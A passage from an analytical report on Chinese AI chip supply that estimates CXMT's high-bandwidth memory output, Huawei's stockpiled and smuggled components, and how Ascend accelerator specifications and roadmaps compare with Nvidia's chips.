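| 50% | 262 | 33 | 6.6 | 2.4 million | 4.3 million | 7.9 million |
| 70% | 367 | 46 | 9.2 | 3.3 million | 6.1 million | 11.0 million |

Yield matters as much as capacity. The wafers CXMT is forecast to make at the end of 2026 would support almost as many accelerators at a 70% yield as those forecast for the end of 2028 would at a 25% yield.

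Die size is the least certain of the five assumptions, because no public teardown has shown CXMT's HBM dies. A 150 mm² die would cut every result by a fifth. If CXMT also makes the base dies on the same wafers, output would fall by up to another ninth.

These are annual rates, and actual output is much lower in a year when capacity is growing. Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay, so accelerators made in 2026 depend on wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT averaged 4,000 wafers a month in the last five months of 2025 and then expanded steadily towards 30,000 a month, it started about 106,000 wafers in that period. At a 25% yield, those wafers would be enough for 347,000 950DTs.

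Epoch assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. With these assumptions, Huawei would have enough HBM for 295,000 accelerators, somewhat above Epoch's own estimate of 240,000. A yield of 20% would make the two figures match.

If CXMT is running six months behind the forecast, both numbers are too high. CXMT would have reached 5,000 wafers a month only in mid-2026, and Huawei would have had enough Chinese HBM for at most about 170,000 accelerators.

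Grunewald and Akula were more optimistic in February 2026, expecting Chinese companies to make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Their arithmetic works only if they meant 7 million stacks. At a 25% yield, CXMT would have needed about 36,000 wafers a month all year to make that many stacks, more than SemiAnalysis expects it to have even in December.

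### Why CXMT might prefer to make ordinary memory

CXMT's ordinary memory has become extremely profitable because AI companies are buying so much memory that prices have soared. The company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and its operating margin was about 70%. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a higher margin.

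CXMT's spending plans fit these incentives. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion), roughly 70% of it on upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and the rest on research. The prospectus does not mention HBM. This doesn't rule out an HBM expansion, because CXMT can pay for one from its profits without new shareholders, and it has good reason not to advertise a product that the US wants to stop it making.

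Higher HBM prices have also given CXMT more reason to make it. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's revenue to exceed $50 billion in 2026, which works out at about $13,500 per wafer. At a 25% yield, a wafer makes 16 stacks of HBM, so CXMT would need about $830 per stack to match that revenue, plus the cost of stacking. In late 2025, a foreign HBM3E stack cost several hundred dollars in China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen broker now puts the price at about $4,000.

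CXMT probably can't charge smugglers' prices for slower memory, and the price Huawei pays CXMT is not public. But one Reuters source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory. Even at a quarter of the broker's price, HBM would bring in more revenue per wafer than ordinary DRAM. The argument that profits will keep CXMT away from HBM is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, and it would weaken further if yields rose.

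The Chinese state also has influence over CXMT. Government investment funds hold more than 30% of the company, and the city of Hefei financed it through nearly a decade of losses. Another shareholder, Alibaba, needs HBM for its own AI chips. These owners may accept lower profits to secure a domestic supply, as Hefei already has.

### XMC, YMTC and the smaller makers

Other Chinese companies will add little HBM before 2028. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, which would give XMC about 3,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. That assumption isn't based on a count of XMC's machines.

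YMTC, China's largest maker of flash storage, has close ties to XMC and could matter more in the long run. It already joins whole wafers by hybrid bonding to make its storage chips. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* predicts that it will concentrate on stacking and packaging HBM with partners, which would help if CXMT had more good dies than it could stack. YMTC is also moving into DRAM, and Borecraft reports that about half of YMTC's new plant is for DRAM.

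A single YMTC factory may eventually process 100,000 wafers a month, according to Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. If half of those wafers were DRAM and YMTC used a fifth of them for HBM, the share SemiAnalysis forecasts for CXMT in 2028, the factory would produce 10,000 HBM wafers a month. But YMTC has little experience of mass-producing DRAM, and CXMT needed almost ten years to make a profit from it.

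JHICC makes HBM2E in small quantities, mostly for testing and niche products, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin*. HBM2E is too slow for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects JHICC and another small DRAM maker, Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, and cites estimates that China's total DRAM capacity could reach 1.4 million wafers a month by then.

All of these companies also need packaging lines that can stack memory. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* expressed little doubt that CXMT and XMC could establish volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but warned that stacking might limit them even if their dies were good. Wang and colleagues are less worried about stacking, partly because CXMT has worked with Tongfu for some time.

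### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use "proprietary" HBM. It now ships some under its own name but has not said who makes the dies. Grunewald and Akula thought that CXMT might make them, or that Huawei might make the memory itself with partners. Downing still did not name a source for the memory in November 2026.

CXMT is the most plausible maker of the memory in Huawei's 950DT, because no other Chinese company is known to have both suitable DRAM and enough capacity. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. But a Huawei label doesn't prove that the dies are Chinese. Huawei's last flagship, the 910C, used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and only a teardown of the 950DT could confirm whose dies it uses.

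The 950DT's bandwidth also suggests that its memory is unusual. Each of its four stacks delivers 1 terabyte per second, for a total of 4. A standard HBM3 stack delivers about 0.8 and an HBM3E stack up to 1.2. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, four standard stacks would fall almost a fifth short of Huawei's specification.

A custom design could make up the difference with more data lines. Huawei will present one at a chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). It has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as a standard HBM3E stack, so a memory maker with slow dies could match that stack's bandwidth with each line running at a quarter of the speed.

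Yield would fall, though, because Huawei's design bonds five whole wafers together, including their bad dies. If 90% of the dies on every wafer worked, 59% of the stacks would have five good layers. If 35% worked, as Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3 dies, only one stack in 190 would. Spare memory cells can repair some faults, but the design still needs much better wafers than CXMT seems to make now. A conference paper is also not evidence that the design is being produced in volume.

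Huawei's plans for its next flagship chip suggest that its own supply of memory is small. According to Stan's article, Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules prevent them from selling to China.

### Whether memory or processor wafers run out first

The behavior of Chinese companies is the best evidence that memory limits chip output today. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for the 960DT. It would have no reason to do this if it expected to run out of processor dies first, because the extra memory would sit unused. Popa adds that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. The two people who spoke to Reuters said that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output.

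Wafer counts lead to the same conclusion. At the 35% processor yield from the earlier example, one SMIC wafer provides 25 pairs of dies for the 950DT. Those pairs need 100 stacks of memory, which take about six CXMT wafers at a 25% yield, three at 50% or two at 70%. If SMIC allocated 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend, the maximum in Patel and colleagues' baseline, Huawei would need 122,000 HBM wafers a month at a 25% memory yield. CXMT's forecast for the end of 2026 is a quarter of that.

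Processor wafers would be the limit only if SMIC did much worse. JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 implied that Ascend would get only about 5,600 wafers a month. If the Ascend 950 also had a yield of 13%, the pessimistic case for SMIC's N+3 process, those wafers would provide about 52,000 pairs of dies a month. Those pairs would need memory from fewer than 13,000 HBM wafers. On SemiAnalysis's path, CXMT and XMC would have been supplying Huawei with that much by the middle of 2026.

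That is hard to reconcile with the memory shortage in the autumn, unless CXMT is far behind schedule. It may well be, so the shortage does not prove that SMIC's yields are good. SMIC's chips and memory could both be scarce, with memory the scarcer.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM wafers to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, so the limit should shift. The next table shows when Huawei's share of the HBM would be enough for a given number of Ascend wafers. It uses the 35% processor yield and Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it. It also includes XMC's smaller output.

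| Processor wafers a month for Ascend | HBM yield of 25% | HBM yield of 50% | HBM yield of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2027 | Late 2026 |
| 20,000 | After 2028 | Mid-2028 | End of 2027 |

CXMT won't have SK Hynix's yield in 2026 or 2027, so the last column mainly shows how much yield matters. If CXMT reached a 50% yield by 2028, the limit would shift around mid-2028 at 20,000 Ascend wafers a month. A six-month delay in the wafer forecast would push the shift to the end of 2028 or later.

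Huawei's choice of chips could move these dates in either direction. A 950DT with 144 GB needs 12-high stacks, which use 50% more memory dies than 8-high stacks and fail more often. Later chips may need far more memory. Epoch assumes the Ascend 980 will have 384 GB, equivalent to 16 of the 24 GB stacks. The 950PR has the opposite effect because it uses processor dies but no HBM.

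## Stockpiled parts, smuggled memory and substitutes

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, by Patel and colleagues' count. Those totals are a poor guide to what China can make alone, because most of the accelerators contained foreign parts. TSMC made many of the processor dies, and South Korean companies made nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Analysts expected Huawei to use up its stocks of both by the end of 2026.

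### The processor dies from TSMC

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Officials told CSIS that Huawei got "more than 2 million", which is compatible with this count, although Tom's Hardware reported the officials' figure as "as many as two million".

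Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a Chinese company, Sophgo. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies. To get 2.9 million usable dies, Huawei would need a yield of about 73%, which is high for such a large die but possible if it also uses dies with a few faulty cores. Sophgo denies any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

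These dies could have covered everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 shipments included 653,000 910Cs. If the rest of that year's shipments were 910Bs, and up to half of the 2024 units were 910Cs, Huawei needed at most 2.2 million working dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies during this period, but Huawei's past shipments are weak evidence of what SMIC can produce because Huawei could have reached the same totals without them.

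In October 2025 TechInsights reported that it had taken apart multiple samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips’* identifies the memory as HBM2E. The samples show that Huawei was still using TSMC dies in its best chip of 2025, but they are too few to establish what share of all 910Cs had foreign dies.

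In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes Huawei uses them up in 2026. Any that remain have little value without matching memory, and they can't go into the Ascend 950, which uses a smaller die of a different design.

### Thirteen million memory stacks

Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took full effect. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of them to Samsung, which had won little business from Western accelerator makers and sold to Chinese customers instead. Those customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Stan reports that SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, so the SK Hynix memory in the 910C probably also came through other buyers.

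Epoch AI starts from these 13 million stacks to estimate how much memory Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work. A 910B has 64 GB of memory, or four stacks, and a 910C has 128 GB, or eight.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | – | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 × 80% | 10.4 |
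| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.80 | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.80 | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | – | 2.8 |

The 910Bs and 910Cs in the table are Epoch's estimate of production in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs:

*2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000*

This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, while a 90% share would have left enough for 410,000. Using CSIS's packaging yield of 75% would lower Epoch's result to 215,000.

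Epoch then raises the figure to 430,000 by assuming that Huawei also put smuggled memory into 910Cs in 2025 and so saved some of its stockpile. This step is less certain, because Epoch assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, whereas the dismantled 910Cs contained HBM2E, and it is unclear whether a 910C can use the newer types. But whether Huawei used the smuggled memory in 2025 makes little difference to total output. If it had kept that memory for 2026, it could have made 280,000 910Cs and about 200,000 additional 950DTs, or 480,000 in total instead of 430,000.

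Patel and colleagues calculate that the whole stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if every stack went to Huawei and every package worked. Under Epoch's assumptions about Huawei's share of the stacks and the packaging yield, the total falls to about 1 million.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025, while Epoch expects it to last into 2026. According to TrendForce, CSIS thought in March 2025 that Huawei had enough for more than a year of production, which is compatible with either date. The shortage and price increases of autumn 2026 also suggest that little of the stockpile is left.

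### Smuggled memory

Nobody has published a reliable count of the HBM smuggled into China. The most detailed recent report, by The Information, gives no shipment volumes and relies heavily on anonymous dealers, as TechRadar, quoted by Stan, points out.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled memory on the published revenues of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of involvement. It treats their revenue above a normal level as smuggling income, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Epoch calls the estimate "highly speculative" and recommends treating it as a scenario.

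An estimate of 80,000 accelerators implies about $180 million of unexplained revenue, and Epoch's figure for 2025 implies about $450 million. A decline would fit with what Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025, that this particular trade had stopped after they exposed it. They thought other sources might exist, but Epoch's method would miss any such sources.

The price assumption could cause an even larger error. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits Chinese prices in late 2025. The Shenzhen broker's recent price of about $4,000 is eleven times as high. If the distributors had earned that much per stack, $180 million would represent memory for only about 7,000 950DTs. They probably earned much less, because the broker's price includes the profits of everyone in between and applies only to late 2026. Even so, Epoch's 80,000 could be several times too high.

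TrendForce reports that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, which is better evidence that HBM is scarce in China than of how much is smuggled in. A 950DT needs four stacks, but if one package in five fails, Huawei has to buy five stacks for each accelerator it can sell. At $4,000 each, five stacks would cost $20,000, about the price Epoch AI assumes for the entire accelerator. Huawei could pay this for a limited number of urgent orders, but it would have to raise prices substantially to build most of its output this way.

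### If smuggling grew enormously

Epoch AI also estimates how much smuggling could help in principle. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to roughly 11 million, or about 11% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia that year.

Epoch considers such a flow implausible. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion. That implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes, almost 13 times the capacity of the pre-control stockpile. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion, depending on whether each stack held 36 or 24 gigabytes.

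Huawei would probably run out of processor dies first. An H100-equivalent takes about four Ascend 950 dies, so 11 million would take 44 million dies, or 55 million to allow for packaging losses. At the earlier example's yield of 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 92,000 wafers a month for Ascend alone. Patel and colleagues forecast 80,000 wafers a month for all of SMIC's advanced chips in 2027. Better yields or denser chips could reduce the number of wafers needed, but 11 million is best read as an upper bound.

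Smaller amounts of smuggled memory could still matter to China. If Huawei smuggled in as much memory as it received from Chinese makers, it could double its output in 2028, though that would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's output.

### Slower memory in the 950PR

Huawei's other response to the shortage is the Ascend 950PR, whose memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, though CXMT may instead have developed a custom design for Huawei.

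Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which carries the 950PR, has 112 GB of what the company calls "proprietary HBM", named HiBL 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. But the specifications support Epoch's reading. Although the 950PR and the 910C both have 128 GB, the 950PR's memory is only half as fast as the old HBM2E in the 910C, which makes it too slow to do what HBM normally does in an accelerator.

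How much this matters depends on the work. A language model first reads the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decode. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte. To write a token, the accelerator has to read all 50 GB from memory, so for a single user its maximum speed is:

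*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 50 GB*

That is 80 tokens per second for the 950DT and 32 for the 950PR, even though both chips do arithmetic equally fast.

During prefill, the accelerator can apply each parameter it reads to many tokens of the prompt at once. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, and a 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second. To keep the processor fully busy, a 950DT has to process about 125 tokens each time it reads the parameters, and a 950PR about 313. A prompt of several thousand tokens is more than enough for either chip, so the 950PR's slow memory has little effect on its prefill speed.

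An accelerator can also write answers for many users at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. But a 950PR would need more than 300 simultaneous users to keep its processor busy. Each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the accelerator has to read again for every new token. Each added user therefore means another cache to read, and with long conversations, reading the caches can take up more bandwidth than reading the parameters.

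Training involves both kinds of work. When a model learns from existing text, the accelerators process many tokens together, much as they do in prefill. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores, so the accelerators spend much of their time on decode. This is one reason Patel and colleagues have doubts about LPDDR, which they extend to GDDR, the memory in graphics cards. Huawei's plans are consistent with this view. Peddie reports in *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor* that the company aims the 950DT, not the 950PR, at training and decode.

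Patel and colleagues also reject such memory for large-scale use of finished models, but their objection seems too strong for prefill. Nvidia sells a chip with almost the same specifications as the 950PR, the RTX Pro 6000, which has 1.6 terabytes per second of GDDR bandwidth. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American AI companies were using it for prefill. But a prefill chip must be paired with a chip that can generate the answers. In 2026 Huawei can pair its 750,000 950PRs with 910Cs as well as 950DTs. After the stockpiled memory runs out, new 950PRs will depend more on the supply of 950DTs, and therefore on HBM.

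### Which sources Huawei can renew

The TSMC dies are probably a one-time gain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator, and a second purchase of millions of large, nearly identical dies would be harder to disguise now that foundries know what to look for. However, according to TrendForce, CSIS warned in 2025 that other companies allowed to order from TSMC might be tempted to do so for Huawei, and that Huawei could try the same with Samsung or Intel.

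Huawei can't legally rebuild its HBM stockpile under current rules, because building it depended on the gap between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. A change in US policy could reopen that supply. Patel and colleagues report that China asked for looser HBM controls in trade talks in 2025 but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. That request supports their view that memory was the more urgent shortage.

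Smugglers can bring in new memory every year, as long as foreign factories keep making it and someone is willing to sell. But this supply is small and expensive by every available estimate. In Epoch's estimated mix for 2026, 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators are 910Cs that use stockpiled memory, and only 80,000 accelerators depend on newly smuggled memory. To replace the 910Cs in 2027, Huawei will need much more HBM from Chinese makers.

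LPDDR is the easiest source to renew, because CXMT already makes it in volume. Wang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary memory wafer provides more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, which implies roughly 1,200 GB per ordinary wafer. At that rate, 750,000 950PRs would need about 8,300 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses, or less than 3% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the 950PR's memory. The supplier may be foreign, but CXMT could provide it. The supply of processor dies from SMIC and the demand for prefill chips would limit 950PR output long before memory did.

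Huawei does not seem to want to rely on slower memory for long. Epoch AI finds no further use of it in the specifications Huawei has published for its accelerators through 2029. The company could change its plans if HBM remains scarce, or if new kinds of models need less memory bandwidth, though Nvidia would also benefit from such models.

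## What Ascend chips can do

Huawei's best accelerator of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, although it reads its memory slightly faster. Huawei plans to roughly double the speed with each new generation until 2029 and to link thousands of chips into systems that work like one machine. Chinese developers already run their models on Ascend chips, but the leading developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips.

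### Specifications and roadmap

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) set out Huawei's plans for the 950, 960 and 970 chips and promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. Slides from April 2026 still listed the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). In September the company split the 960 into two chips, as it had done with the 950. According to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), the 960DT, for training and for generating answers, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR, for reading prompts, is due in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned.

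The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS, or thousand trillion operations per second. The figures from the 960DT onward are Huawei's plans, as reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.78 (16-bit) | – | 0.79 | 128 | 3.2 | On sale |
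| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | On sale |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | On sale |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 1.01 | 288 | 9.6 | Plan |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 1.01 | 192 | 2.4 | Plan |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 1.82 | 288 | 14.4 | Plan |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 3.64 | 384 | 38.4 | Plan |

The H100-equivalents follow Epoch AI's method, with the H100 at 1.979 PFLOPS:

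*950DT: 1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.51*

For the 910C, the comparison uses 16-bit speed. Xu put 384 of these chips at 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 each, and the H100 reaches 0.989:

*910C: 0.78 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 0.79*

By this measure the 960DT will be the first Ascend to equal an H100, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it.

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced the 2027 launches of the Ascend 960DT and 980 himself (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), and the company had kept its promise to start producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026. Violante (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, is therefore too sceptical about the dates when he treats the figures for both chips as rumours of doubtful reliability. The performance figures deserve more caution, because some of them still lack a datasheet, as Peddie (2026) points out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap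 forward again*, and Huawei has already changed its targets for the 970.

A launch date is also a poor guide to volume. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, so SMIC must have started the wafers for a March 2027 launch by about July 2026. Unless SMIC started many wafers by then, Huawei can't ship many 960DTs until later in 2027.

Huawei's planned gains in 4-bit speed overstate how much faster its chips would become at training, because developers mainly use 4-bit numbers to run finished models. From the 950 to the 970, 4-bit speed would rise sevenfold, but 8-bit speed only 3.6-fold. The 950 is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the 960PR, 970 and 980 would be about four times as fast. The 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

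A faster chip doesn't necessarily give China more computing power per wafer. SMIC will make the Ascend 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950. Unless Huawei greatly improves the design, it will need roughly twice as much processor silicon per chip to double the 950's speed, so each wafer would provide about half as many 960s as 950s.

### Why the gap to Nvidia depends on the measure

Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in arithmetic speed will grow to about 17.5 times with Nvidia's next chip, Rubin.

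| Nvidia chip | Launch | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Speed relative to 950DT | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 2.0 (8-bit) | 2.0 times | 3.4 | 0.8 times |
| B300 | 2025 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 6.8 times | 8 | 2.0 times |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 35 (4-bit) | 17.5 times | 22 | 5.5 times |

The two measures differ because they depend on different parts of the package. Arithmetic speed depends on the processor dies. The B300's two dies are nearly the maximum size and have about twice as much silicon as the 950DT's pair. That explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of three or more comes from denser transistors, better arithmetic units, clock speed and a larger power budget. Bandwidth depends on the memory stacks. By Huawei's specification, each stack in the 950DT delivers about 1 terabyte per second, as in the B300, but the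 950DT has four stacks and the B300 has eight.

A B300 would therefore generate an answer for a single user about twice as fast as a 950DT, but the gap is much wider for processing long prompts and for training. For most training, the gap is still less than sevenfold, because Nvidia gave the B300 extra capacity specifically for 4-bit numbers.

A lower price can also narrow the gap. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's chip buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic but the same bandwidth. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 offers 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

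Huawei's marketing supports Epoch's estimate for Rubin. Xu said a system of 8,192 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned Rubin rack. That rack has 72 chips, each with two dies, which Xu counted as 144 processors. Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, so one Rubin chip would have about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT.

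### Larger systems

Frontier models don't fit on one accelerator, so chips have to share the work and exchange data constantly. Huawei designed the 970 for models with 10 trillion parameters or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 35 of these chips.

Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips in a rack with copper cables. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once (engineers call such a network non-blocking). Between racks, the speed drops to 0.1 terabytes per second, so developers try to keep the heaviest communication inside a rack.

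Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei links more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs in 16 racks, with copper inside each rack and optical fibre between them. The network is non-blocking and gives each chip 0.4 terabytes per second. That is less than half of what a Blackwell gets, but the whole system can move 154 terabytes per second, compared with 65 for Nvidia's rack.

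The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can't keep that property. Its 8,192 chips are arranged in eight groups of 1,024, each with 16 racks of 64 chips. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second per chip is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network. Distant chips may receive that data much more slowly, because it has to cross several shared links, any of which can become congested.

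Huawei's own projections suggest that its larger system will train models less efficiently than its smaller one. Xu expected the new SuperPoD to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. It has 21 times as many chips and almost 27 times the peak speed. If his estimates are right, the share of peak speed that the larger system uses for training would be only about 64% of the smaller system's share. He did not present these figures as measurements, and communication between chips may not explain the whole difference, because the smaller system's peak speed is for 16-bit numbers.

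Large systems suit some models better than others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, and how quickly they can start each one matters more than how much data each link can carry. Epoch AI thinks this workload could suit a SuperPoD well, provided the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

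Huawei seems to be planning smaller training systems for the 960 generation. 杨 describes a 960 system with 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS of 8-bit speed, which matches the Atlas 950 SuperPoD's speed with half as many chips. Its optical parts sit next to the processors, which shortens the electrical path. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) also reports a system of 15,488 chips with up to 120,000 PFLOPS. That is about 7.7 PFLOPS per chip, which matches the 4-bit speed of the 960PR but not the 960DT, so Huawei is probably advertising its largest system with the 960PR, the chip for reading prompts.

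Beyond single SuperPoDs, Huawei talks about clusters of up to a million processors, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* mentions one of almost that size planned for 2027. A million processors would be two thirds of the 1.5 million units that Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, so chip supply limits these clusters more than networking does. Wang said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, but AsiaOne notes that he didn't give their sizes. Smaller customers will also be able to rent computing power through a cloud service, and TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the planned start in China.

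### Power, space and failures

A developer who needs many more chips for the same work also needs more power, floor space and repairs. The extra switches and optical modules that connect the chips also use electricity, take up space and break down. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres, and 32 of those cabinets hold only communications equipment.

A rough calculation shows how failures add up. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the network, fails once in five years on average:

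*days between failures = 5 × 365 ÷ number of chips*

A 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 25 days, and a SuperPoD with 8,192 chips would have one every five hours. It is fairer to compare systems with the same total speed. By Xu's figures, Nvidia would need about 480 Rubin chips to match the SuperPoD, and they would have a failure every four days. If a training run can't route around a broken part, it has to restart from its last saved state, so frequent failures can waste a lot of computing time.

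Optical links are a particular worry. Xu acknowledged that existing ones were not reliable enough for a system of this size. He claimed that Huawei had redesigned the components to make them 100 times as reliable, and that the network could detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Assembly could also be difficult, since Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip Blackwell rack.

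Power use is likely to become a bigger disadvantage over time. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, while SMIC's processes will improve only slightly before 2030. Huawei can gain some efficiency by running more silicon at lower speeds, but that requires more wafers.

### The record on training

The best-known attempt to train a frontier model on Ascend chips is DeepSeek's failed run for R2. This doesn't prove the 950DT will fail too, because the run involved only one developer and used the 910 series, which lacks the 8-bit format that the 950 supports. But Huawei's engineers were helping, so it's hard to blame the failure on inexperience with the tools.

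In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were still training largely on Nvidia's chips, then using more domestic chips to run the finished models. Huawei is one exception, having trained its own Pangu models on Ascend hardware. But a chipmaker can adapt its models and chips to each other, so Pangu is weak evidence of what an outside developer could do on Ascend.

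DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, and use them to run its models. A developer that moves this work to Ascend chips can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's output can therefore speed up Chinese training even if nobody trains a frontier model on Ascend chips.

### The software gap

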